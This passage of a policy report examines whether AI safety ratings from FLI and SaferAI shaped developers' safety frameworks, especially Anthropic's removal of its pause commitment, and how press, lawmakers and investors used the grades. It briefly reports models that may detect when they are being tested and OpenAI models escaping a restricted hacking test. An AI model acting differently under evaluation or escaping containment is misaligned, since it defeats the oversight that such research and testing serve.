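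The complaint was only partly fair. Anthropic defined "dramatically" as roughly a thousandfold rise in effective computing power within a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. The old threshold was also less precise than it looked. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misreporting that threshold when it tested an earlier model. He withdrew the accusation after a commenter worked out that Anthropic had probably meant half of a broad type of task, of which the five it listed were only a sample. Someone else checked SaferAI's claims one by one and agreed that the policy was vaguer and the threshold for AI research much higher, but doubted that the original had ever been precise.

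Anthropic staff took part in that discussion but didn't reply there to SaferAI's criticism. One employee explained the company's terminology for test results. Another defended the lack of independent audits, saying he knew of no third party able to carry one out. Someone from METR answered that companies' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic had given its own reasons for the looser wording. It wrote that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It had also finished one round of tests three days late under version 1.0, and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

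Another change in version 2.0 mattered more for the pause commitment than the thresholds did. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe. Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But in a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This made the promise to pause conditional on what competitors did.

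Anthropic loosened the policy further after SaferAI lowered its score. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before it had models at the level below. In May, about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In July SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% on its new scale, and Anthropic still had the highest score.

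### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. This version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the hardest requirements into the second category. One of these is security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against chemical and biological misuse.

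Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay a model, both tied to competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety, and delay until it can.

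A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In the situation that worries critics most, a close race against careless competitors, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. They explain that the old policy began with a high level of safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins lower and adds safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

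In return, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets, not hard commitments, and it will grade itself against them. It also publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally as well. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only under certain conditions, which no model had met when version 3.0 came out, though Anthropic said it was already running trial reviews.

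### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) says its old policy worked in some ways, pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But Anthropic also gives three reasons why the promise to pause no longer made sense.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But once its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

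The political climate had also turned against regulation, particularly in Washington, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

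In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one company pauses and the rest don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had ever had to pause because of it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer defence the same day, speaking for himself. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them. He thinks the old policy gave Anthropic's staff bad incentives. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, with little visible benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that models were less capable,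 or safeguards stronger, than they were, though he doesn't think they gave in to it.

This is probably the best argument for the change, partly because it is awkward for a company's employee to admit. A promise that punishes a company for finding danger gives it a reason not to look hard. But removing the punishment also removes the company's promised response to danger. Some of the incentive not to look hard also remains, since a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still trigger a delay if Anthropic is far ahead.

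Karnofsky also says that Anthropic's goal of making its models resist attempts to extract help with biological weapons was difficult but achievable, and he believes the company would not have got as far without the policy. He says the goals for the next safety level were so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope those would be enough. He expects a specific roadmap to motivate people more, even though Anthropic no longer threatens to stop training models if it misses a goal.

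### The case against the change

Several critics who replied to Karnofsky online thought Anthropic had broken its word. One said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot.

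Others argued that if Anthropic can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders think keeping it would be unwise, then it has only described its current intentions. Karnofsky replies that rewriting the policy took him a year of effort, so the company can't really change it at will. Critics also complained that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it can't influence, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could use his large audience to argue that a pause is possible and desirable. One critic pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to profit if the company keeps growing, which gives them a financial reason to find a pause unwise.

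Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later came to support it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Honouring the promise would have put the company behind its competitors, and using the escape clause would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little risk. So they preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and explain why.

They still worry that releasing a dangerous model will now do less damage to Anthropic's reputation, because a Risk Report that admits to high risk won't cause the same outcry as a broken promise. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest easier promises that it could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing a model above a certain capability. These options weaken the defence that Anthropic had to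 choose between an impossible promise and a flexible one.

### Did ratings play any part?

Neither Anthropic's announcement, Karnofsky's defence nor the GovAI analysis mentions outside ratings. Karnofsky answers many objections about regulators, competitors and the timing of the change, but nobody seems to have asked him whether it would lower Anthropic's grades.

The ratings were available throughout. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. By then SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's score, and the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had given Anthropic's framework a D+. The institute published two more editions while Anthropic worked on the new version.

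Karnofsky comes closest to discussing outside ratings when he explains why other companies wouldn't simply publish empty Risk Reports. He says outsiders can compare what companies publish, and this will press them to match the best. He wants that pressure to depend on companies' practices and not just on the text of their policies. This is an argument against the kind of rating SaferAI produces, though he doesn't name the group. He does believe in the reputational pressure that FLI relies on, but the goals he describes are ones companies set for themselves. Staff work hard to reach them, he says, because missing a published goal would embarrass the company.

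Anthropic credits no rater or outside critic in the policy's changelog, which runs from the first version to version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Two entries might still reflect outside criticism. On 2 April, five weeks after critics complained about the lost promise, Anthropic added that it might pause even where its two remaining promises don't require it, and described this as mostly a clarification. In July it revised the threshold for automated research because of issues that had "come up in discussion", but didn't say with whom.

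The changelog doesn't record every influence, though. When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it thanked "many external groups" for their feedback, and it had shared its methods with government institutes and independent experts. SaferAI could have been one of those groups, but its downgrade came after the announcement.

### The other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards conditional on what competitors did before Anthropic released version 3.0. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described the protections in its framework as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI revised its framework that April so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta dropped its pause commitment in its new framework, published in April 2026.

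OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't have been copying version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Meta published its new framework six weeks after Anthropic's. Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and Meta may have done so, but there is no direct evidence of it.

All of these companies stood to lose the most from pausing if none of their competitors paused. Ratings can't solve that problem, because raters grade each company separately and don't make any of them wait.

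### What the change cost in grades

In July 2026 FLI's panel called the frameworks a "moving goalpost". Axios concluded that the companies' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had built anything durable to replace it. Anthropic's grades didn't reflect this.

| FLI edition | Anthropic's policy at the time | Promise to pause | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
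| December 2024 | Version 2.0 | General, with an escape clause in a footnote | D+ | 2.13 |
| December 2025 | Version 2.2 | The same | C+ | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | Version 3.3 | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | B- | 2.66 |

Anthropic's framework got its lowest grade when it still included the general promise to pause, and its highest after Anthropic removed that promise. The panel and the indicators changed between the first edition and the last, so the rise from D+ to B- doesn't measure how much the policy improved. But the grade also rose between December 2025 and July 2026, when the indicators barely changed.

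The panel had reasons to give a better grade. Anthropic had started publishing Risk Reports, set out public goals and described its governance in more detail. These changes make the company easier to check, and a panellist judging the whole framework could reasonably decide that they outweighed the lost promise.

Averaging makes that kind of exchange hard to see. Suppose a panellist grades a framework on five equally weighted points and gives it a C, worth 2.0, on each. The company then drops its pause commitment and gets an F on that point, but improves its reporting, outside review and internal oversight enough to get a B on each. The average rises from 2.0 to 2.2. If nothing else had improved, the average would have fallen to 1.6, but the overall score would have dropped by only about 0.07 because the framework is one of six domains.

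A panellist who thought the pause commitment was essential could have given the whole framework an F. Either few panellists did so, or other panellists' grades outweighed theirs. FLI doesn't publish individual grades, so it's unclear which happened.

The overall score is even less informative. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from a C+ to a B-, which added about 0.07 points to its overall score, going by the standard value of each letter. In the same edition, its grade for information sharing fell from an A- to a B+, which subtracted the same amount. The overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, so an investor or journalist who looked only at that number would have concluded that little had changed.

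### Were the ratings too weak, or the promises too poor?

One argument is that the ratings were too weak. SaferAI was the only rater that clearly marked Anthropic down for loosening its policy, and Anthropic loosened it again. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score by 0.3 points out of 5, and Anthropic still ranked first in its ratings the next July. Anthropic has also come first in every edition of FLI's Index. A company at the top of every ranking loses little by weakening a promise, especially if its competitors are weakening theirs.

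A harsher rating probably would not have kept the commitments in place. Karnofsky expected that meeting the old requirements could mean pausing for years while competitors took the lead. A lower grade would have done much less harm. Raters may still be able to influence decisions that place little burden on a company, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but a pause is about the most burdensome thing they could try to hold a company to.

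The alternative explanation is that the promises were a poor thing to grade. Anthropic had an escape clause from the beginning and widened it in 2024. Its thresholds depended on tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed them, and even well-informed readers disagreed about what the most precise threshold meant. By July 2026 Anthropic was still rewriting its threshold for automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Williams and Freund were right to doubt that the company would ever pause, a rater who gave it credit for promising to pause was rewarding a commitment it wouldn't have kept.

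This explanation is persuasive about the highest safety levels but less so about the rest of the policy. Karnofsky says the policy led Anthropic to build stronger protections against misuse than it would otherwise have had. He mainly credits everyone in the company knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, not the threat of a pause. A rater could usefully have graded the company on achievable goals like that one. Anthropic could also have designed the policy better by replacing the old promise with some of the smaller, unconditional ones that Williams and Freund suggested.

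Anthropic wanted to drop its promise to pause because the promise was poorly designed, and the weakness of the ratings helps explain why dropping it did the company so little harm. FLI could have done more to defend the promise while it was still in place. In July 2025, when Karnofsky had been arguing inside the company for the rewrite for about five months, FLI made two requests of Anthropic, and neither was to keep the promise.

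## How do journalists, lawmakers and investors use the ratings?

Journalists use the ratings most visibly, and they have written very different stories about the same grades. Campaigners, including FLI itself, cite the low grades to argue for binding laws. Investors seem to care more about safety incidents than about grades, judging by how reporters and analysts covered Anthropic's stock-market filing in autumn 2026.

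### What each outlet led with

Kachwala's Reuters story on the December 2025 AI Safety Index opens with FLI's finding that safety practices were "far short of emerging global standards". Its first sentence names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta together, although Anthropic had come first and Meta sixth, and the story gives no grades or ranking. FLI counts on reputation to make companies improve, but coverage like this embarrasses the top company as much as one near the bottom.

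Two days later Fortune published Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), a story from the newsletter Tech Brew that did single out companies. According to Fortune's headline, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned "some of the worst grades possible", and Kulp lists all eight companies in order. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got the same F for existential safety as those three, but Fortune's readers have probably heard less about them. Kulp also reported that Meta was the only American company that hadn't returned FLI's survey. Meta returned the next one, perhaps partly out of embarrassment, though FLI had also advised it to.

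In July 2026 Axios led with the weakened pause commitments and put the ranking second. The public-radio programme Here & Now did the same in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). AFP, whose story NDTV carried, began with the ranking and soon reported that Meta had risen two places and xAI had fallen three. That made Meta's progress look larger than it was, because Meta would have come fourth even with its December score.

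| Story | Led with | Company reply printed | What it told readers about FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kachwala for Reuters, December 2025 | Practices far below global standards | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Has raised concerns about AI risk; early support from Elon Musk |
| Kulp for Fortune, December 2025 | Low grades, especially for existential safety | None | Recruited signatories for a statement against superintelligence |
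| Axios, July 2026 | Retreat from safety pledges | Mistral | Has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk |
| AFP in NDTV, July 2026 | Ranking | Mistral | An "AI safety think tank" |

Part of the difference comes from the editions, because the retreat from pledges only became a main finding in July. But the outlets also differed in how clearly they told readers that FLI, which grades the companies, also campaigns. Axios was the plainest. Kulp mentioned that FLI had enlisted Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am to sign its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Kachwala's Reuters story reported the same call but attributed it to a group including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, without saying that FLI was behind it.

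Caveats can also disappear when one news outlet retells another's story. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, summarised the Axios report but left out Axios' warning about FLI's advocacy and Mistral's objection to the method. It described FLI as a nonprofit research institute.

None of the four stories in the table quotes an independent expert on whether the grades were fair. The comments on the Index come from Max Tegmark, who heads FLI, or from the companies. Quoting a governance researcher with no connection to either would have helped readers more than another company statement about rigorous testing.

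### Errors in the coverage

AFP's story swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai, and other outlets reprinted the mistake. On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, Z.ai came fifth and DeepSeek eighth. AFP correctly puts xAI just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral near the top of the story, but further down it lists the three Chinese developers as "DeepSeek (fifth), Alibaba Cloud (sixth) and Z.ai (eighth)". NDTV printed both passages in one article, with a note that its staff had edited only the headline. The South African broadcaster eNCA carried the same wrong line in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

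Swapping Z.ai and DeepSeek matters a little more than most errors because Z.ai had answered FLI's survey and DeepSeek hadn't. Readers of the syndicated text were wrongly told that DeepSeek had done better than Z.ai.

Coverage of the December 2025 edition had its own mistakes, which are easy to check against the scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

- Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) told viewers that only two companies had earned a C grade. Three had: Anthropic and OpenAI with a C+, and Google DeepMind with a C.
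- Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* claimed that no company had scored higher than a C. The headline is also too strong, because Z.ai narrowly outscored Meta.
- Asia Financial also listed OpenAI among the companies that hadn't replied to Reuters, apparently because it had copied the early version of the story.

Both incorrect grade counts made the results look worse than they were. Two small errors don't prove a pattern, but the low grades made the results newsworthy, and reporters in a hurry are more likely to exaggerate the newsworthy part of a story than to understate it.

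Headlines can also misstate what a rating measures. The Independent titled its December story *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*, but FLI hadn't measured which AI does the most harm. A company can get a poor grade for publishing too little even if its product is fairly harmless. The article itself describes the Index accurately and includes statements from OpenAI and Google.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) treats press coverage of the Index as a success in itself. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), which has more than 70,000 subscribers, lists Forbes, The Independent, Fortune, the Los Angeles Times, Reuters and Axios among the outlets that reported on the Index.

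FLI's own publicity also needs careful reading. Its December press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". Three of them had answered the previous survey, so the claim is true only if it means that five companies had never answered at once before.

Reporters also repeat FLI's claims about its influence without testing them. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half of the companies now took part. Axios printed no example of such a discussion, and the share of companies taking part had fallen from five of eight the previous December to five of nine. That December, Tegmark had given Fortune a more specific example, Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy,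 but Google DeepMind had only described the policy in its survey answers.

### Ratings in the argument over laws

Lawmakers can cite a rating as a fact, for example by quoting a score in a hearing. They can also use it to argue a point, usually that voluntary promises have failed. When drafting a law, they can turn an item from the rating into a legal requirement. Only this last use forces a company to do anything, and it is also the hardest to trace back to a rating.

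FLI itself uses the Index to argue for regulation. When the December edition came out, Tegmark complained to Reuters that AI companies were less regulated than restaurants, and he made the same comparison with sandwiches in Fortune. He wanted a body like the US Food and Drug Administration that would make companies convince experts a model is safe before selling it. The newsletter announcing the Index also celebrated New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, and attacked a White House order meant to discourage state AI laws.

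FLI can therefore use good and bad results alike. If companies answer the survey and publish more, it can say the Index is working, and if the grades stay low, it can say the case for a law is stronger. These claims are compatible, because companies can improve and still fall far short. But a legislator should know that FLI, which supplies the grades, would welcome the law that the grades are meant to support.

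United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, a blog post about the first edition of the Index, follows the same reasoning. It lists the grades, from a C for Anthropic to an F for Meta, and concludes that the differences show an urgent need for standardised regulation and independent oversight. The post has no legal force, though, and many people who had never seen the Index already wanted regulation.

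New York's RAISE Act covers two subjects on which FLI grades companies, but the overlap doesn't show that legislators took the requirements from the ratings. Developers must explain in detail how they handle each part of their safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic had a safety framework more than a year before FLI graded any company, so the legislators could have got the idea from the companies. FLI called the law "a huge win" in its newsletter but didn't claim that the Index helped to pass it.

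The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, a bill in the US Congress, shares its subject and most of its name with the index that a Stanford-led team published that October. The resemblance doesn't show whether one led to the other, because academics and legislators were worried about AI developers' secrecy at the same time, and "foundation model" was by then a common term for large general-purpose models.

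Raters have borrowed from lawmakers. The Stanford-led team and FLI both based some of their questions on EU rules. In December 2025, FLI wrote that companies fell short of emerging global standards, and it gave the EU's code of practice as its example. An American legislator who quoted that finding in support of a new law would therefore be relying partly on European rules.

A plain count may be easier for lawmakers to use than a grade, because they don't have to defend anybody's judgement. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release. SemiAnalysis also noted that China's safety guidance sets no mandatory duties tied to what a model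 can do. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the count can't show that Chinese developers are worse. Those developers may also have run tests they didn't publish.

A rating has influence only if it changes a decision. A citation doesn't establish that, because legislators often look for evidence after they have made up their minds. A rating can appear in every speech for a bill without winning the bill a single vote. It can also have influence without being cited, as when a staff member reads a report and puts one of its ideas into a draft without naming the source.

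### What investors look at

Anthropic's share offering gave investors an unusually good reason to care about AI safety. The company devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in the main part of its draft prospectus to risks and 48 to its business (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The version it filed publicly on 26 October 2026 had 335 pages, 93 of them on risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

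Wang and Soni mention no outside safety rating in their account of the draft. The filing is long and could cite one in a passage they thought too minor to mention, but the passages they quote attribute possible harm to Anthropic's reputation to safety incidents. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models weren't involved. Ranking first in FLI's Index would not protect Anthropic from the effects of a competitor's accident.

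Trevor Noren, an analyst at the investment research firm Sage Road Research, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He thought the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. An investor with that worry would want to know how often the models misbehave and whether customers leave when they do. A letter grade that also covers whistleblowing and watermarks would not help much.

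Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Ratings could in theory link that spending to returns by showing customers and shareholders which companies deserve the reward. But Anthropic also warned that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety. FLI bases its grades mostly on what companies publish, so the grades can't be more reliable than the tests behind them.

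When investors talk about ratings, they usually mean credit ratings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's long newsletter post on the public filing, discusses the credit rating on Anthropic's bonds, which is BB+, one notch below investment grade. That notch matters because many funds may only buy investment-grade bonds, so it affects who can lend to Anthropic and at what price. Fund managers don't have to act on the C+ that FLI gave Anthropic for safety.

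Investors and safety raters can measure different things under the same word, "governance". PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" before the filing and expected a score between 5.5 and 8.5 afterwards. It wanted to know whether the founders would keep control and what would happen to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. In July, FLI gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, based partly on how the company treats whistleblowers. Zvi explains that, according to the filing, the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, which answers PitchBook's question about control.

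FLI's grades have reached small investors at least once. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index*, an item from the stock traders' social network Stocktwits, lists the July 2025 grades alongside the ticker symbols of Alphabet and Meta. It reports that Stocktwits users were "bearish" about Anthropic and "extremely bearish" about OpenAI, the two top-ranked companies. Neither was publicly traded at the time, and the item doesn't compare users' mood before and after the grades came out.

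### What customers can use

Companies that buy AI have more practical uses for a rating than shareholders do, and the advice they get is sensibly cautious. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told technology buyers that the Index is better for comparing how suppliers govern themselves than for choosing a product. It recommended that buyers ask a supplier for:

- current test results, and independent tests where they exist
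- procedures for responding to incidents
- monitoring after release
- an explanation of any major change to its safety commitments.

The last item follows directly from the panel's finding on pause commitments, and it shows how a rating could be useful even if nobody relies on the grade. A large customer that asks why a promise has disappeared may get an answer that FLI wouldn't. But eWeek gives no evidence that buyers have started asking. Some developers had already told the Stanford-led team that customers wanted more information, so a supplier that answers such questions may not be responding to a rating.

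Timing also limits how useful the grades are to a buyer. The eWeek article appeared on 9 August, more than two months after FLI stopped collecting evidence. It links to a report of OpenAI models escaping from a restricted test of their hacking ability, the kind of event a buyer would want a safety rating to take into account.

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a newer index, the Safety Index, aimed more directly at people choosing a model. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how it combines four public tests with one of the company's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. Buyers can use the results to avoid models that refuse harmless requests or create a liability by answering harmful ones. The index doesn't cover who can stop a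 release or whether a model's developer protects whistleblowers.

Because there are two "Safety Indexes", a company could truthfully advertise a high rank on one and leave out the other. The results can differ widely. Z.ai's model came first on one refusal test, while FLI's panel gave the company a failing grade on risk assessment.

A company would find it awkward to advertise that it leads FLI's ranking, because it would have to explain why the top grade was a C+. Other people may mention the ranking without the grade. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) introduced Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, though FLI's panel had only graded it highest of nine. Krishan used the description to add force to a story about Claude's reported link to the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

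## How could anyone show that a rating caused a change?

To show that a rating changed what a company did, someone has to estimate what the company would have done without it. For example, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy within a year of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asking for one. If Anthropic would have published the same policy in the same month anyway, FLI's request had no effect, even though the policy came soon after it. Nobody can observe an Anthropic that FLI never graded, so researchers need a substitute, usually a similar company that nobody rated.

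Researchers have found such substitutes in other industries. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done the same for AI developers.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

FLI graded only nine companies in July 2026, so a scandal or a change of leadership at one of them can move the average more than a grade is likely to. FLI also picks companies mainly because their models rank near the top of a public leaderboard. The developers it leaves out already differ from the graded ones before any grades come out, and reporters and regulators probably watch them less closely. Comparing the two groups would therefore partly measure how prominent the companies are.

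Companies also choose how much to cooperate with raters. A company whose leaders care about safety is more likely both to answer a rater's questions and to improve its practices, so cooperation and improvement can be correlated even if the questions have no effect.

Raters change their methods between editions. The Stanford-led team changed most of its indicators in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has kept its indicators steadier, but between December 2025 and July 2026 its panel lost Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman and gained Robert Trager. In December, FLI needed grades from only three panellists to score a domain. If one of three graders is replaced by someone who marks every company a full letter lower, each company loses a third of a point in that domain even if it has changed nothing.

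Raters also depend on what companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews earlier scorecards and concludes that all of them are limited by how little outsiders know about companies' internal practices. This makes it hard to detect a change, and also hard to tell whether it came after the rating, as it must have if the rating caused it.

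Even changes to published documents are easy to miss. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions left out 30% of the material changes to commitments. For another 34%, the accounts named the commitment or its general area but not what had changed. Companies also replaced the text of nine files without changing the version label, so two researchers who downloaded the same labelled version at different times could have different texts.

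Zhu's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded the texts independently.

### Laws that arrived at the same time

Governments now ask developers for some of the same things that the raters do. The table covers the four sets of rules that the Future of Life Institute showed its panel in July 2026 as background, not as grading criteria.

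| Rules | Timing | Some of what developers must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025; the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Companies that sign give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and each update |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework, and within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification |
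| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A detailed account of how they handle each part of their framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force or set to take effect, according to FLI in July 2026 | FLI sets its provisions beside the indicators they resemble |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), which also reports that developers must register from November 2026.

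A legal deadline fell in each of the two gaps between FLI's last three editions. Duties under the AI Act began between the July and December 2025 editions, and SB 53 took effect between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. A company that improved its grade over either period may have been preparing for the law. The next comparison will have the same problem, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

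In one case, the wording of a company document points clearly to a law. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework promises to publish changes with a justification within thirty days, and Zhu found that this promise follows the text of SB 53 almost word for word. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025, the month before the law took effect, and July 2026. Nobody has found a similar match between a company's policy and a rater's recommendation.

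Companies can also raise their grades just by following the law, because raters have borrowed from legislation. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, what may have been the first scorecard of major AI companies, in 2023, used a rubric based on the European Parliament's proposal for the AI Act. A company that followed the proposal would have scored well even if nobody there had heard of the scorecard.

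The raters may also have influenced the law. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 transparency index into the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and into a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own project and don't say which provisions came from it. If they are right, some of the law's effect on companies came from the index, and a researcher who subtracted everything due to the law would underestimate the index's effect. Comparing an early draft of the AI Act's transparency rules with the version adopted after the index came out would give better evidence than the raters' account.

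### A comparison that looks convincing

A simple test seems to be whether FLI's scores held up better for companies that answered its 2026 survey than for those that did not. The table leaves out Mistral, which had no score in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes | Yes |
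| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | No | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No | No |

For the five companies that answered in 2026, the changes total −0.13, an average of −0.03. For the three that didn't answer, they total −1.18, an average of −0.39. The gap between the two averages is 0.37 points, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+.

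Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Of the 56 ways to pick three companies from these eight, only two give a total fall of 1.18 or more. But the companies weren't picked at random, so this is no evidence of why the two groups differ.

Two thirds of the gap comes from companies that did not change whether they answered the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered both times and lost 0.09 points on average, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud answered neither time and lost 0.33. Starting or stopping therefore can't explain the 0.24 difference between the two groups. Only Meta and xAI changed whether they answered, and other things could have affected their grades. Meta published a new safety framework in the same period, and xAI lost marks from its panel for what one reviewer called "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

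Part of the gap also comes from the grading itself, because answering the survey counts towards the grade even if the company changes nothing else. FLI's scores are therefore a flawed measure of FLI's influence.

But the survey probably doesn't explain everything that looks like its effect. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F in the edition in which it stopped answering, and FLI's whistleblowing questions count toward that grade. However, the governance grades of DeepSeek, which had never answered, and Z.ai, which answered both times, also fell from a D to an F. The panel seems to have marked these companies harder for having little to show, whether or not they answered the survey.

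The groups also differed before the comparison began. In December 2025 the five companies that would answer the next survey averaged 1.86, and the three that wouldn't averaged 1.06. Companies with more safety staff and more published documents can answer the survey more easily, and they may also find it easier to keep up as the panel expects more.

FLI graded all eight companies, so even a perfect version of this comparison could only show how answering a survey affects a company's grade, not how being graded affects the company.

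### What a better study would look like

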